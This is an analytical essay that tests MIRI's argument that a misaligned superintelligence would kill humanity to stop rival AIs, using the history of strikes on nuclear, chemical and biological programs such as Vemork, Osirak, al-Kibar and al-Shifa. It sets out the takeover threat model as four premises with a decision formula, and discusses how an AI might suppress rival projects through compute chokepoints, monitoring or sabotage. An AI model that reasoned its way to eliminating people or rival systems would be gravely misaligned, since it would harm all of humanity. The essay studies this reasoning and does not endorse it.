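# Counterproliferation against weapons programs as a precedent for an AI preventing rival AIs

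## The argument that an AI would kill people to prevent rival AIs

Counterproliferation is action by one state to stop, slow or reverse another's acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. To do this, states since the 1940s have bombed reactors, wrecked centrifuges, killed scientists and sent inspectors into factories, but none has killed off the rival's population. These efforts delayed some weapons programs by years and others by very little.

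Some writers on AI risk describe a similar problem in which an AI takes the place of the attacking state. They suppose that people build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and that it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. People could then build a second superintelligence. The first would have a reason to prevent that, and these writers expect it to do so by killing everyone. The record of state counterproliferation is one of the few sources of evidence on whether an actor has to go that far to keep a dangerous technology from others.

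### Soares's post and its footnote

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years. His *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) is a short post on why an AI indifferent to people would not leave them alone. His answer is mostly about energy. Living things hold energy that an AI could use, and an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its output would freeze the Earth, however it treated the people there.

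Soares then adds rivalry as a further reason for a conclusion he already regards as established. A humanity that has just produced one superintelligence could produce another "if left unchecked". Soares grants that people alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but a second one "could in principle be a problem". He argues that taking people apart for materials is probably easier for the first superintelligence than building all of its infrastructure to withstand whatever people come up with.

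In a footnote, Soares considers letting people live and monitoring them instead. The AI would have to detect and shut down every attempt to build a competing superintelligence while people tried to evade the monitoring. Soares writes that killing them "sounds much easier" and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Neither the two-sentence footnote nor the rest of the post estimates what resources the monitoring would take or how often it would fail.

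After arguing that a capable enough AI would replace humans with better trading partners once it could make them, Soares adds in another footnote that it would really act before that point, "so that we don't create other AIs". An AI could therefore have this motive while human labor was still of some use to it.

### Restatements in 2025

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, appeared on the institute's website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. It lists three kinds of behavior that would make a misaligned superintelligence deadly. One is "competition for control." The paper argues that people are a threat to such an AI because, if nothing else, they could build a second superintelligence with different goals, and that an AI with "an easy way to eliminate all rivals" would probably use it. The other two are taking the resources that people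 live on and building so much machinery so fast that waste heat and pollution make the planet uninhabitable.

This version of the argument drops the comparison with monitoring and adds that killing people is permanent, since the AI would "never have to worry about them again". Permanence is a real consideration, because dead people cannot rebuild a program. Inspections of a weapons program, by contrast, have to continue, and a bombed plant may need bombing again, because programs go through reconstitution, the rebuilding that follows damage or dismantling.

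Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, gave much the same list in October 2025 on the Modern Wisdom podcast episode *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. He said people might inconvenience the AI by firing nuclear weapons as well as by building a rival. On the podcast Clearer Thinking that month, Soares emphasized a different argument, that humanity would die as a side effect of the AI's building projects, as ants die when people build a skyscraper. The rivalry argument is one of several that MIRI's writers offer, and they would not give up their conclusion if it failed. It is still worth testing separately because it is the only one of these arguments with a history of comparable human efforts to draw on.

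MIRI uses words such as "motive" and "goal" to describe only behavior. An AI is goal-oriented in this sense if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. It doesn't need feelings or human-like desires to do this, just as the chess program Stockfish doesn't need to feel fear to defend its position.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Soares nor MIRI sets the reasoning out step by step. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

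1. A second superintelligence would endanger the first.
2. Humans left alive and unhindered could build one.
3. Stopping them by lesser means is less reliable than killing them, or costs more.
4. The AI does not value human lives enough to make up the difference.

If all four hold, and the AI is able to kill everyone, it does so.

Premise 1 depends on how far ahead the first machine is, so it is most plausible soon after the first superintelligence appears. A newcomer trained in one data center might pose little danger to an AI that had been building its own industry for years. MIRI allows for something like this, since its point about runaway construction covers an AI too powerful to regard humans as threats. Premise 2 is hard to dispute as worded, because the people who built the first machine would still have their knowledge and, unless something had happened to them, their computers.

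For premise 4, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that almost no problem has happy, healthy, free people as its most efficient solution. An AI would keep humans for their usefulness only if they were the best means to something it preferred, and for nearly any preference they are not. It might still care about people slightly, for their own sake. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals, but his post does not argue for this. The post's claim is conditional on a fully indifferent AI, as he insisted several times when commenters pressed him for more.

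Premises 3 and 4 work together, and a little notation shows how. Let *L* be what the AI would lose if a rival appeared. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a rival if the AI relies on lesser means and *p*₂ the chance if it sets out to kill everyone, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of the two policies. Let *h* be the value the AI places on human survival. Then it kills if

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂) > *h*.

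Premise 3 is that the left side is greater than zero, and premise 4 is that *h* is too small to outweigh it. Suppose the costs are equal, a rival would deprive the AI of everything it could otherwise obtain, killing leaves no risk, and policing leaves a risk of one in a thousand. The AI then spares people only if their survival is worth more to it than a thousandth of everything it could otherwise obtain. If the risk is one in a billion, their survival only has to be worth more than a billionth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano addressed roughly this case in a reply under the post. If *h* is exactly zero, the AI kills people if doing so has any advantage, however small.

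The history of weapons programs bears only on premise 3. The bombing of a reactor does not show how one superintelligence would fare against another, or whether people could build the second. The history does not help with premise 4 either. States have never exterminated a rival population to stop it from building a bomb, but that is no evidence about what an indifferent AI would do. States held back for reasons that included conscience, law, allies and the fear of retaliation, while the AI in the argument has no conscience and perhaps none of the other reasons. How well states' less extreme measures worked, and what drawbacks they had, may carry over to AI.

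Those means were also more varied than the ones Soares considers. He compares killing with two alternatives, hardened infrastructure and pervasive monitoring. States have also destroyed plants, sabotaged equipment, targeted a few specialists and made deals, often combining several of these. A fair test of premise 3 has to include such combinations.

### What a few precedents can show

There are only a few cases, and they support weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from them. A method that works 26 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing in all of ten independent cases, so even ten failures out of ten would not rule out a respectable success rate. The actual cases are also not independent, because Israel, the United States, Iraq and Iran were involved in most of them and each side learned from the previous round.

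Governments also choose their targets. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but held back both times. Because governments attacked only when they thought it worthwhile, the record of past attacks may overstate how well the method works, though it may also understate this if states mainly attack the most determined programs.

The record is still useful. A single clear success refutes the claim that nobody can stop a weapons program without mass killing. A well-documented failure can show why an effort failed, for example because an attack hardened the target's resolve or because the work moved underground, and one can then ask whether the same would happen with AI projects. Such cases are more useful than a success rate, which is disputed and depends heavily on what counts as success.

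A superintelligence could presumably do at least as well as a state that succeeded against a similar target with ordinary aircraft and fallible intelligence. It might also succeed where states failed, particularly if they failed through poor information or lack of patience, so failures by states are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they look. However, states have often settled for delay. An Israeli government could count a strike that gained some years as a good result, while an AI that could lose everything to one undetected rival might need a far lower failure rate. A dozen or so cases may be enough to distinguish a method that usually works from one that usually fails, but they are too few to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of zero, and that difference would decide the question for a wholly indifferent AI.

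### The two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, estimates that a state could make one bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. A state can't mine either material, so it has to manufacture, buy or steal it.

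Plutonium for a bomb is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium. Operators then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that they must do this by remote control behind heavy shielding. The reactor can be small by commercial standards; North Korea's at Yongbyon can make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. But a reactor is a distinctive building that gives off a lot of heat, and a program that loses its only one may be unable to replace it for years.

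The uranium route to a weapon requires enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade material contains about 90 percent. The usual method is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in chains. Roughly nine-tenths of the work towards weapons grade is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent. Centrifuge halls give off little heat and fit inside an ordinary industrial building or under a mountain, so they are harder to find than reactors and easier to divide among several sites.

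The general principles of nuclear bomb design have been public for decades, but the main obstacle for most programs is getting the fissile material. Both ways of making it require large plants, specialized equipment and people who know how to run them. These are chokepoints, meaning sites, materials or skills that a program needs and cannot easily replace. Most forms of counterproliferation are attempts to find a chokepoint and deny it to the program.

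### Compute, training and weights

An AI project has its own requirements. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares says that developers train a modern model by assembling a huge number of computers and a huge amount of data, then running an automatic process that adjusts the trillions of numbers inside the model against trillions of pieces of data. Training takes most of a year in a data center that draws as much electricity as a city. The specialized chips and the data centers that house them are called compute, and developers need compute again to run the finished model.

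Training produces a set of adjusted numbers, the model weights. In the same conversation, Mounk describes them as a giant file stored somewhere, and raises with Soares the natural idea that people could delete a dangerous model's file or switch off its data center. That the weights are a file would also matter to an AI trying to stop people from building a rival. At two bytes per number, a trillion numbers take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. No stage of a nuclear program produces anything comparable, because plutonium cannot be copied.

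The need for compute may also shrink. Soares points out that a human brain learns from far less data than current AIs do and runs on about as much power as a light bulb, which implies that far more efficient training methods are possible. A future rival might need much less electricity than a city uses.

For now, though, the hardware is large and conspicuous enough that MIRI's own policy relies on monitoring it. *The Problem* calls for governments to track the relevant chips and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored, secured locations. The 2023 footnote treats a similar arrangement as more trouble for an indifferent AI than killing everyone. The two positions are compatible, since monitoring could be more trouble for the AI and still be workable for governments. But premise 3 then depends on how much easier killing everyone would be than monitoring, when both are feasible.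 MIRI's program would not support a claim that policing human AI projects is impossible.

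## What counts as stopping a program, and how often attacks have done so

Premise 3 holds that lesser means of stopping a rival are less reliable than killing everyone, or cost more. Testing it requires a clear idea of what the lesser means should achieve. Writers on counterproliferation use the word "success" for four different results of an attack:

- It destroys the target, such as a reactor or a centrifuge hall.
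- It produces a net delay, which is the difference between when the state would have had the weapon without the attack and when it could have it afterwards, counting any extra effort that the attack provoked.
- It changes the government's intention, so that the government no longer wants the weapon.
- It brings about permanent prevention, meaning that the state never gets the weapon and would have got it otherwise.

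An attack can achieve one of these without the others. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 destroyed the reactor, but estimates of the resulting delay differ. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put it at up to 15 years, while the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), found no substantial delay. According to *Revisiting Osirak*, a history that draws on Iraqi sources, the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also changed its intentions, setting off a secret weapons program that had not existed before.

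### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a program needs five years of work, and after three years an attack destroys two years' worth, leaving four years of work. At the old pace, the program finishes at the end of year seven, two years late. If the government doubles the pace after the attack, the program finishes at the end of year five, as originally scheduled, and the attack causes no delay.

More generally, let *R* be the work that remained just before the attack and *D* the work that the attack destroyed, both measured in years at the old pace. Let *k* be the factor by which the pace changes afterwards. Then

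net delay = (*R* + *D*) / *k* − *R*.

In the example, *R* and *D* are both two years. If the government then works 1.5 times as fast (*k* = 1.5), the delay shrinks from two years to eight months. If it works three times as fast, it gets the weapon eight months sooner than it would have without the attack. The delay is zero when *k* equals 1 + *D*/*R*.

The historical record suggests that early attacks work better than later ones, although this arithmetic alone favors waiting. If an attack comes after one year and destroys everything done so far, *D* is 1 and *R* is 4, so the government only has to work 25 percent faster to make up the loss. A later attack has more to destroy and leaves less time to catch up. The advantage of attacking early has to do with how early programs are organized and how easily governments abandon them.

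Nobody can observe *R* or *k* directly. To estimate *R*, historians have to judge what would have happened to a program without an attack, and some programs would have failed anyway. The pace is almost as hard to measure. Saddam Hussein reportedly increased the staff and budget of Iraq's program more than fifteenfold after the Osirak raid, but a program's pace doesn't rise in proportion to its budget.

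### Intention and permanence

Attacks may strengthen a government's wish for the weapon. The political scientist Kunal Singh gives several reasons in *The Limits of Military Coercion in Halting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2021). Leaders who give in under attack may face a political backlash at home, and rival factions may unite behind the bomb. A state that started its program despite a known risk of attack has also shown that the risk does not deter it.

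Singh also draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who analyzed threats during the Cold War and argued that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment. A state that wants a bomb to deter attack will be just as exposed after giving up the bomb, so it has little reason to believe an attacker's promise to leave it alone.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro are more optimistic about force. They argue that a state weaker than its adversary can't get the bomb unless an ally protects it, because even an implicit threat of attack can stop it. Singh accepts part of this. He writes that most weak states never start a program, and that those that do have probably considered the risk of attack and prepared for it.

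Singh makes an exception for small, secret programs in their early stages. A government can quietly drop such a program because its public and political rivals may never have known it existed. Israel kept silent after bombing the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, and Syria did not restart its program. Singh considers this the only attack that ended a nuclear weapons program.

Stephen Collins (2025), in *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will*, finds no clear case since 1970 in which force ended a program for good. He excludes even Syria, citing evidence that its nuclear activities may have continued elsewhere. He credits diplomacy with ending six programs, those of Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Four of the six were American allies, and Washington could press them in ways it cannot press an enemy. His test for Syria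 is also demanding, since a state can continue some nuclear activities without having a workable route to a bomb.

A temporary delay can become permanent prevention if something else stops the program in the meantime. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the U.S. National Security Council, argued that the Osirak raid delayed Iraq just long enough for the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end its nuclear program. Reiter denies that the raid caused a substantial delay, but a delay can still lead to prevention in this way. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, similarly says that later events held back the Iraqi and Syrian programs for much longer than the technical damage would have.

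The same mechanism could help the AI in Soares's argument. If a rival could threaten that AI only in its early years, delaying the rival by a few years may work as well as stopping it permanently.

### What attacks cost

The number of deaths caused by attacks on weapons programs varies enormously. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly as a way to keep Iraq from developing such weapons. That war had killed 2,205 American service members by mid-January 2006, not counting Iraqis, according to *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College.

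Attackers also risk retaliation. When the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994, some American commanders feared that a limited strike would turn into a general war. A North Korean defector who had attended high-level military meetings put the chance of such escalation at about 80 percent. According to a 1995 estimate, a general war could kill as many as 100,000 Americans and cost $100 billion.

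A program that survives an attack is often harder to attack again. Reiter writes that since 1981 governments have reinforced their facilities, built duplicates and kept locations secret. Outsiders may then lose track of the program. Albert Wolf notes in 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned* that Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of June 2025. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that an attack can also give the outside world a false sense of security, so that governments stop looking for a program just as it becomes secret.

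Finally, an attacker may be trying to stop a program that doesn't exist. Iraq had no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and no program to make them, when the United States invaded in 2003.

Unlike a state, an indifferent AI would give no weight to deaths. It would care a great deal about programs becoming secret and harder to track, because this raises *p*₁, the chance that a rival appears while the AI relies on lesser means.

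### Sixteen attacks, 1942 to 2007

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann produced the main quantitative study of whether such attacks work. They began it in 2007, after the al-Kibar raid, by listing every state attack on nuclear facilities since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. They counted an attack if a state used force against a facility related to a nuclear weapons program and meant to delay the bomb. Their analysis of the consequences covers 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007.

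The study found that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective. Some failed as military operations, and in others the attackers did not know where the important facilities were, as with the United States and its allies in Iraq in 1991.

The peacetime result rests on only two cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only the Israeli raids on Osirak and al-Kibar as peacetime strikes since 1941, and scholars still disagree about whether the Osirak raid caused any delay. The wartime group is larger but mixed. It includes Iraq's repeated raids in the 1980s on the power plant that a West German company was building at Bushehr, Iran. Iraq bombed the plant as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets, so the failure of those raids to end a weapons program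 is weak evidence about attacks designed for that purpose.

The study is more useful for the conditions it identifies. In both Iraq and Syria, the important facilities were in one place, Israel knew where it was, and the program depended on foreign suppliers. An attack can frighten suppliers off. France, which had built Osirak, refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the raid. All three conditions are typical of young programs, and Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that attacks have worked best when they came well before the target was close to a bomb.

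This explains why history does not follow the arithmetic of the worked example. A young program could in theory make up its losses by working slightly faster, but it often lacks the specialists and suppliers to speed up at all, and its government has invested little enough that it might give up. Braut-Hegghammer similarly expects attacks to discourage states with minimal facilities, to have mixed results against states partway to making their own fissile material, and to speed up work on the bomb in states that have mastered the whole process. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and three or four countries are too few to confirm it.

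Early attacks are also the hardest to justify in law. A preventive strike removes a capability before it becomes a threat, and the further off the threat is, the weaker the attacker's claim of self-defense. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because international condemnation is most likely under the conditions in which attacks work. An AI that did not care about law would not face this paradox and could strike as early as its information allowed.

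The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fall outside these 16 cases and fit the earlier pattern badly. Attackers had previously chosen states they suspected of seeking a nuclear option over states on the threshold of a weapon. Iran was near that threshold, and as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) points out, its capability did not deter the attacks.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested. They also thought it was unlikely to work, because Iran had many sites and enough expertise of its own to rebuild them. Early assessments of the 2025 strikes supported their doubts about whether an attack would work. Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that the strikes may have set the program back only by months, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t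 help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) estimates a setback of several months to a few years at best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals*, written after the war of 2026 began, concludes that air attacks alone cannot eliminate a program.

Part of the disagreement over how often attacks work comes from what each author counts.

| Source | What the author counts | Result |
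|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Kreps | 16 attacks on nuclear facilities, 1942–2007 | Modest delay from peacetime attacks, less from wartime ones |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Three targeted efforts, in Norway, Iraq and Syria | Attacks can slow early programs and may speed up advanced ones |
| Singh | 29 states that sought the bomb, including three that others attacked | One program ended, in Syria |
| Collins | Programs that ended for good since 1970 | None clearly through force, six through diplomacy |

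Singh's three countries are Iran, Iraq and Syria. He leaves out wartime Germany, though the Allies attacked its heavy water supply in occupied Norway. With Germany included, attackers have hit the programs of four countries that did not yet have the bomb, and none of the four was among the ten states that had built nuclear weapons by 2021. Few scholars would give the attacks most of the credit. Germany lost the war, Iraq lost a war and then came under intrusive inspections, and Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015. Still, for an actor that cares only whether a rival gets the weapon, this record is better than the pessimistic literature suggests.

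### Chemical and biological programs, and al-Shifa

Reiter's 2006 monograph covers attacks on chemical and biological programs as well as nuclear ones, and reaches a harsher conclusion than Kreps and Fuhrmann. Reiter finds that limited strikes are generally ineffective, for two reasons. Some targets were never close to having the weapon, so there was little to delay. Others expected an attack and had hidden or spread out their facilities, so the attackers missed most of the program.

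Only the second cause gives any support to premise 3. Reiter counts the Allied attacks on Germany's heavy water as a failure because he thinks scientific errors would have kept Germany from a bomb anyway. He also counts as failures the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which targeted a dormant program. The attackers wasted effort, but no weapon resulted. An AI in their position would have had no reason to regret choosing lesser means. It should worry instead about attacks that leave a live program running, and Reiter's clearest example is the bombing of Iraq in 1991.

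Poor intelligence underlies both causes, and his examples include both underestimates and overestimates of weapons programs. In July 1949 the CIA expected no Soviet bomb before mid-1951, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The Allies knew nothing of Japan's nuclear program during the Second World War. The full size of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear only after the Cold War, and India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised the CIA. In 2003, by contrast, intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programs.

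Overthrowing the government avoids part of this problem, because the attacker does not need to know where every laboratory is and a determined leader is no longer in power to rebuild. Reiter accepts that this sometimes works, with Germany and Japan after 1945 as the best examples, but thinks the drawbacks are too great. Congress appropriated $207.5 billion for the Iraq War between 2003 and 2005. The war also created a proliferation risk, because looters took materials useful for weapons and missiles from dozens of Iraqi sites in April and May 2003. Soares's post does not discuss taking control of a government as an alternative to killing its people, though this might be easier for a superintelligence than for an army.

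The hardest case to classify is the American attack on Sudan in August 1998. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, which it accused of helping to make chemical weapons. The administration's public case relied heavily on a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Reiter considers the evidence linking the plant to chemical weapons quite weak and concludes that the attack probably made little difference.

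By the first of the four measures, al-Shifa was a complete success, because the missiles destroyed the factory. If the factory had nothing to do with weapons, the net delay was zero and there was no intention to build them that the attack could change. An attacker can't easily tell afterwards whether it hit a real weapons program. No nerve agent came out of al-Shifa after August 1998, but that would be true whether the missiles had ended a weapons program or only destroyed a source of medicine. A government that judges its intelligence by whether the feared weapon later appears will therefore seldom discover its false alarms.

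False alarms also multiply when weapons plants are rare and look like ordinary ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 chemical plants make weapons, and an attacker identifies all five but also mistakes 1 percent of the others for weapons plants. About ten of the roughly 15 plants on its target list would then be ordinary ones. To be surer of hitting every weapons plant, the attacker has to act on weaker suspicions, which raises the share of ordinary plants on the list. States find such mistakes embarrassing and sometimes stop attacking. An indifferent AI would accept many more of them, with terrible harm to the people nearby, but destroying a long list of suspect buildings would still fall far short of killing humanity.

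### Strikes that governments considered and dropped

Governments have considered many strikes and then decided against them, as the United States did with China and North Korea. Fuhrmann's survey describes several such cases.

The Kennedy administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs against China, which tested a bomb in 1964. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility at Dimona during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack the Y Plant, a key installation there. Washington did not respond positively. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta three times in the 1980s, in a joint operation with Israel. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute. The 1994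 North Korean crisis ended in an agreement.

China, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all ended up with nuclear weapons. The four countries that attackers did hit had none by 2021. This comparison is weak evidence that attacks work, because the two groups already differed before any attack. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, and neither was about to build a weapon. China was vast and could fight back, and North Korea had buried its facilities in narrow valleys. Historians may also have looked harder for abandoned attack plans against states that later got the bomb.

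Choosing easy targets can greatly inflate the success rate. Suppose five of 20 programs each depend on a single site, and attacks would stop four of those five but only three of the other 15. A government that attacks only the five would succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if it attacked all 20.

Some evidence points to a bias in the other direction. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analyzed attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use the bomb or otherwise behave aggressively. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation explained the pattern. If the most threatening governments are also the most determined, the success rate understates what force can do. The count also omits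 successful threats, such as when a state never starts a program because it expects an attack.

The rate probably overstates how often attacks stop well-developed programs. Success depends less on determination than on whether the attacker can find and reach the facilities, and the clearest success was against a state with one reactor. A superintelligence could not limit itself to easy targets, because it would have to stop every project capable of producing a rival, including the best hidden.

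Governments' reasons for holding back also matter, because some of them would not apply to an AI. Indian officials feared international condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. When Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb al-Kibar, Bush declined for fear of "severe blowback", although he later wrote, "The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat." These decisions show that governments thought an attack would do too much political harm or kill too many people, but they don't show whether it would have worked. In North Korea's case, there were also doubts about whether an attack would work. As early as 1993, the U.S. Air Force opposed strikes because important parts of the program might be in places American intelligence did not know about.

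## Attacks on a single vital site: Vemork, Osirak and al-Kibar

An attack accomplishes the most when it hits a chokepoint. The heavy water plant at Vemork in Norway and the reactors at Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria came closer to being chokepoints than any other targets that have been attacked. Attackers wrecked all three, and Germany, Iraq and Syria never got a bomb, but the loss of the site explains much of that outcome only in Syria.

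### Vemork, 1942 to 1944

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, is one of the few materials that do this without absorbing too many neutrons. German physicists wanted it for a reactor that could eventually have made plutonium.

The Germans depended on Vemork, in occupied Norway about 100 miles west of Oslo, for heavy water. The author Neal Bascomb told National Geographic (2016) that it was the only plant in the world producing it. According to *The heroes of Telemark*, a history by the plant's owner, Hydro, new equipment had raised output to 100 kilograms a month by early 1942, and the Germans wanted more.

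The Allies needed several attempts to stop heavy water production at Vemork. In November 1942, two gliders carrying British engineers crashed in Norway, as did one of the aircraft towing them. Forty-one men died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans after being captured. On the night of February 27, 1943, nine Norwegian commandos got into the plant. According to the Nuclear Museum, they did not know why their target mattered. The raid killed nobody. It destroyed 350 kilograms of heavy water and stopped production for a few months, according to *Norwegian Commandos Halt Heavy Water Production*.

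American aircraft then bombed the plant at least twice, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians. David Rodman, writing on a Times of Israel blog, says the damage from this bombing led Germany to eventually abandon Vemork. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians. The whole campaign killed about 80 people, roughly half of them on the attacking side.

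Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months Germany lost at Vemork may have prevented a German victory, but Germany was still years away from a bomb. The United States started its first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, after an industrial effort that employed more than 100,000 people. If Vemork had kept running, and Germany had started a reactor in mid-1943 and matched the American pace, it would have had a bomb in early 1946, after the war in Europe had ended. Germany was in no position to match that pace. Its army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and Germany never built a plant to extract plutonium.

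A shortage of heavy water held back the German reactor. In the last experiment, in a cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, German physicists could not get a self-sustaining reaction because they had too little heavy water and uranium. But a reactor was only the first of several things they lacked, so the sabotage delayed one step of a program that was not going to finish in time.

Vemork was also a chokepoint partly because of a German mistake. The Americans used graphite as their moderator, which was far easier to get than heavy water. German physicists had tested graphite and rejected it because their sample absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities. If they had found the error, they could have stopped depending on Norway. An attacker who targets this kind of chokepoint is relying on the target not to discover the alternative.

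### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor that used ordinary water and made plutonium much less efficiently. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

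Israel tried to delay the Osirak project before bombing it. In April 1979, according to Reiter, its agents set off explosions at a French production plant and damaged the reactor cores meant for Iraq. Iran, at war with Iraq, bombed the site in 1980 with little effect. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes, before it had ever run.

Those who call the raid a success point out that it destroyed the reactor and that Iraq still had no bomb when it faced an American-led coalition in 1991. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article the best defense of this view. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it met supply, scientific and engineering problems it could not overcome. Enrichment also consumed resources that might have gone into secret plutonium reactors. Iraq began planning one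 in 1985, under the name Project 182, and at least one source says it essentially gave up the project in 1988 because enrichment was competing for the same resources.

Reiter gives three reasons for doubting that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. One is that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The estimates he collects differ by a factor of eight:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg, the IAEA's figure for one bomb |
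|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA, in 1983 | about 1 kg | 8 years |

All of these estimates assume that Iraq evaded inspection. The U.S. Congressional Research Service was more doubtful still and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead. Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli figure. The CIA thought Iraq could reach 10 kilograms by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but believed Iraq would struggle to do this without the French or the IAEA noticing.

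Reiter's second reason is that Iraq would have been caught. By his account, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times and falsifying the operating records. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Making plutonium would also have used extra fuel, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped providing it. The French had already developed a low-enriched fuel called Caramel, which was less suitable for making plutonium and useless as bomb material, and by the end of 1981 they had decided to supply nothing else. The Independent (2021) reported on declassified American documents suggesting that the Europeans building Osirak had already quietly contained Iraq's ambitions.

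These controls had weaknesses. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months in 1980, saying Iranian bombing had made the site unsafe, although some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq's commitment to admit French technicians ran only until 1989. Before Caramel was available, France had also sent about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which the raid left untouched. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to use this uranium in a hurriedly built bomb, together with other uranium that it would enrich further.

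The third reason is that the raid made Saddam want the bomb more. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in detention since 1979. Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel in future without a deterrent. Jafar went on to run the weapons program, and he persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

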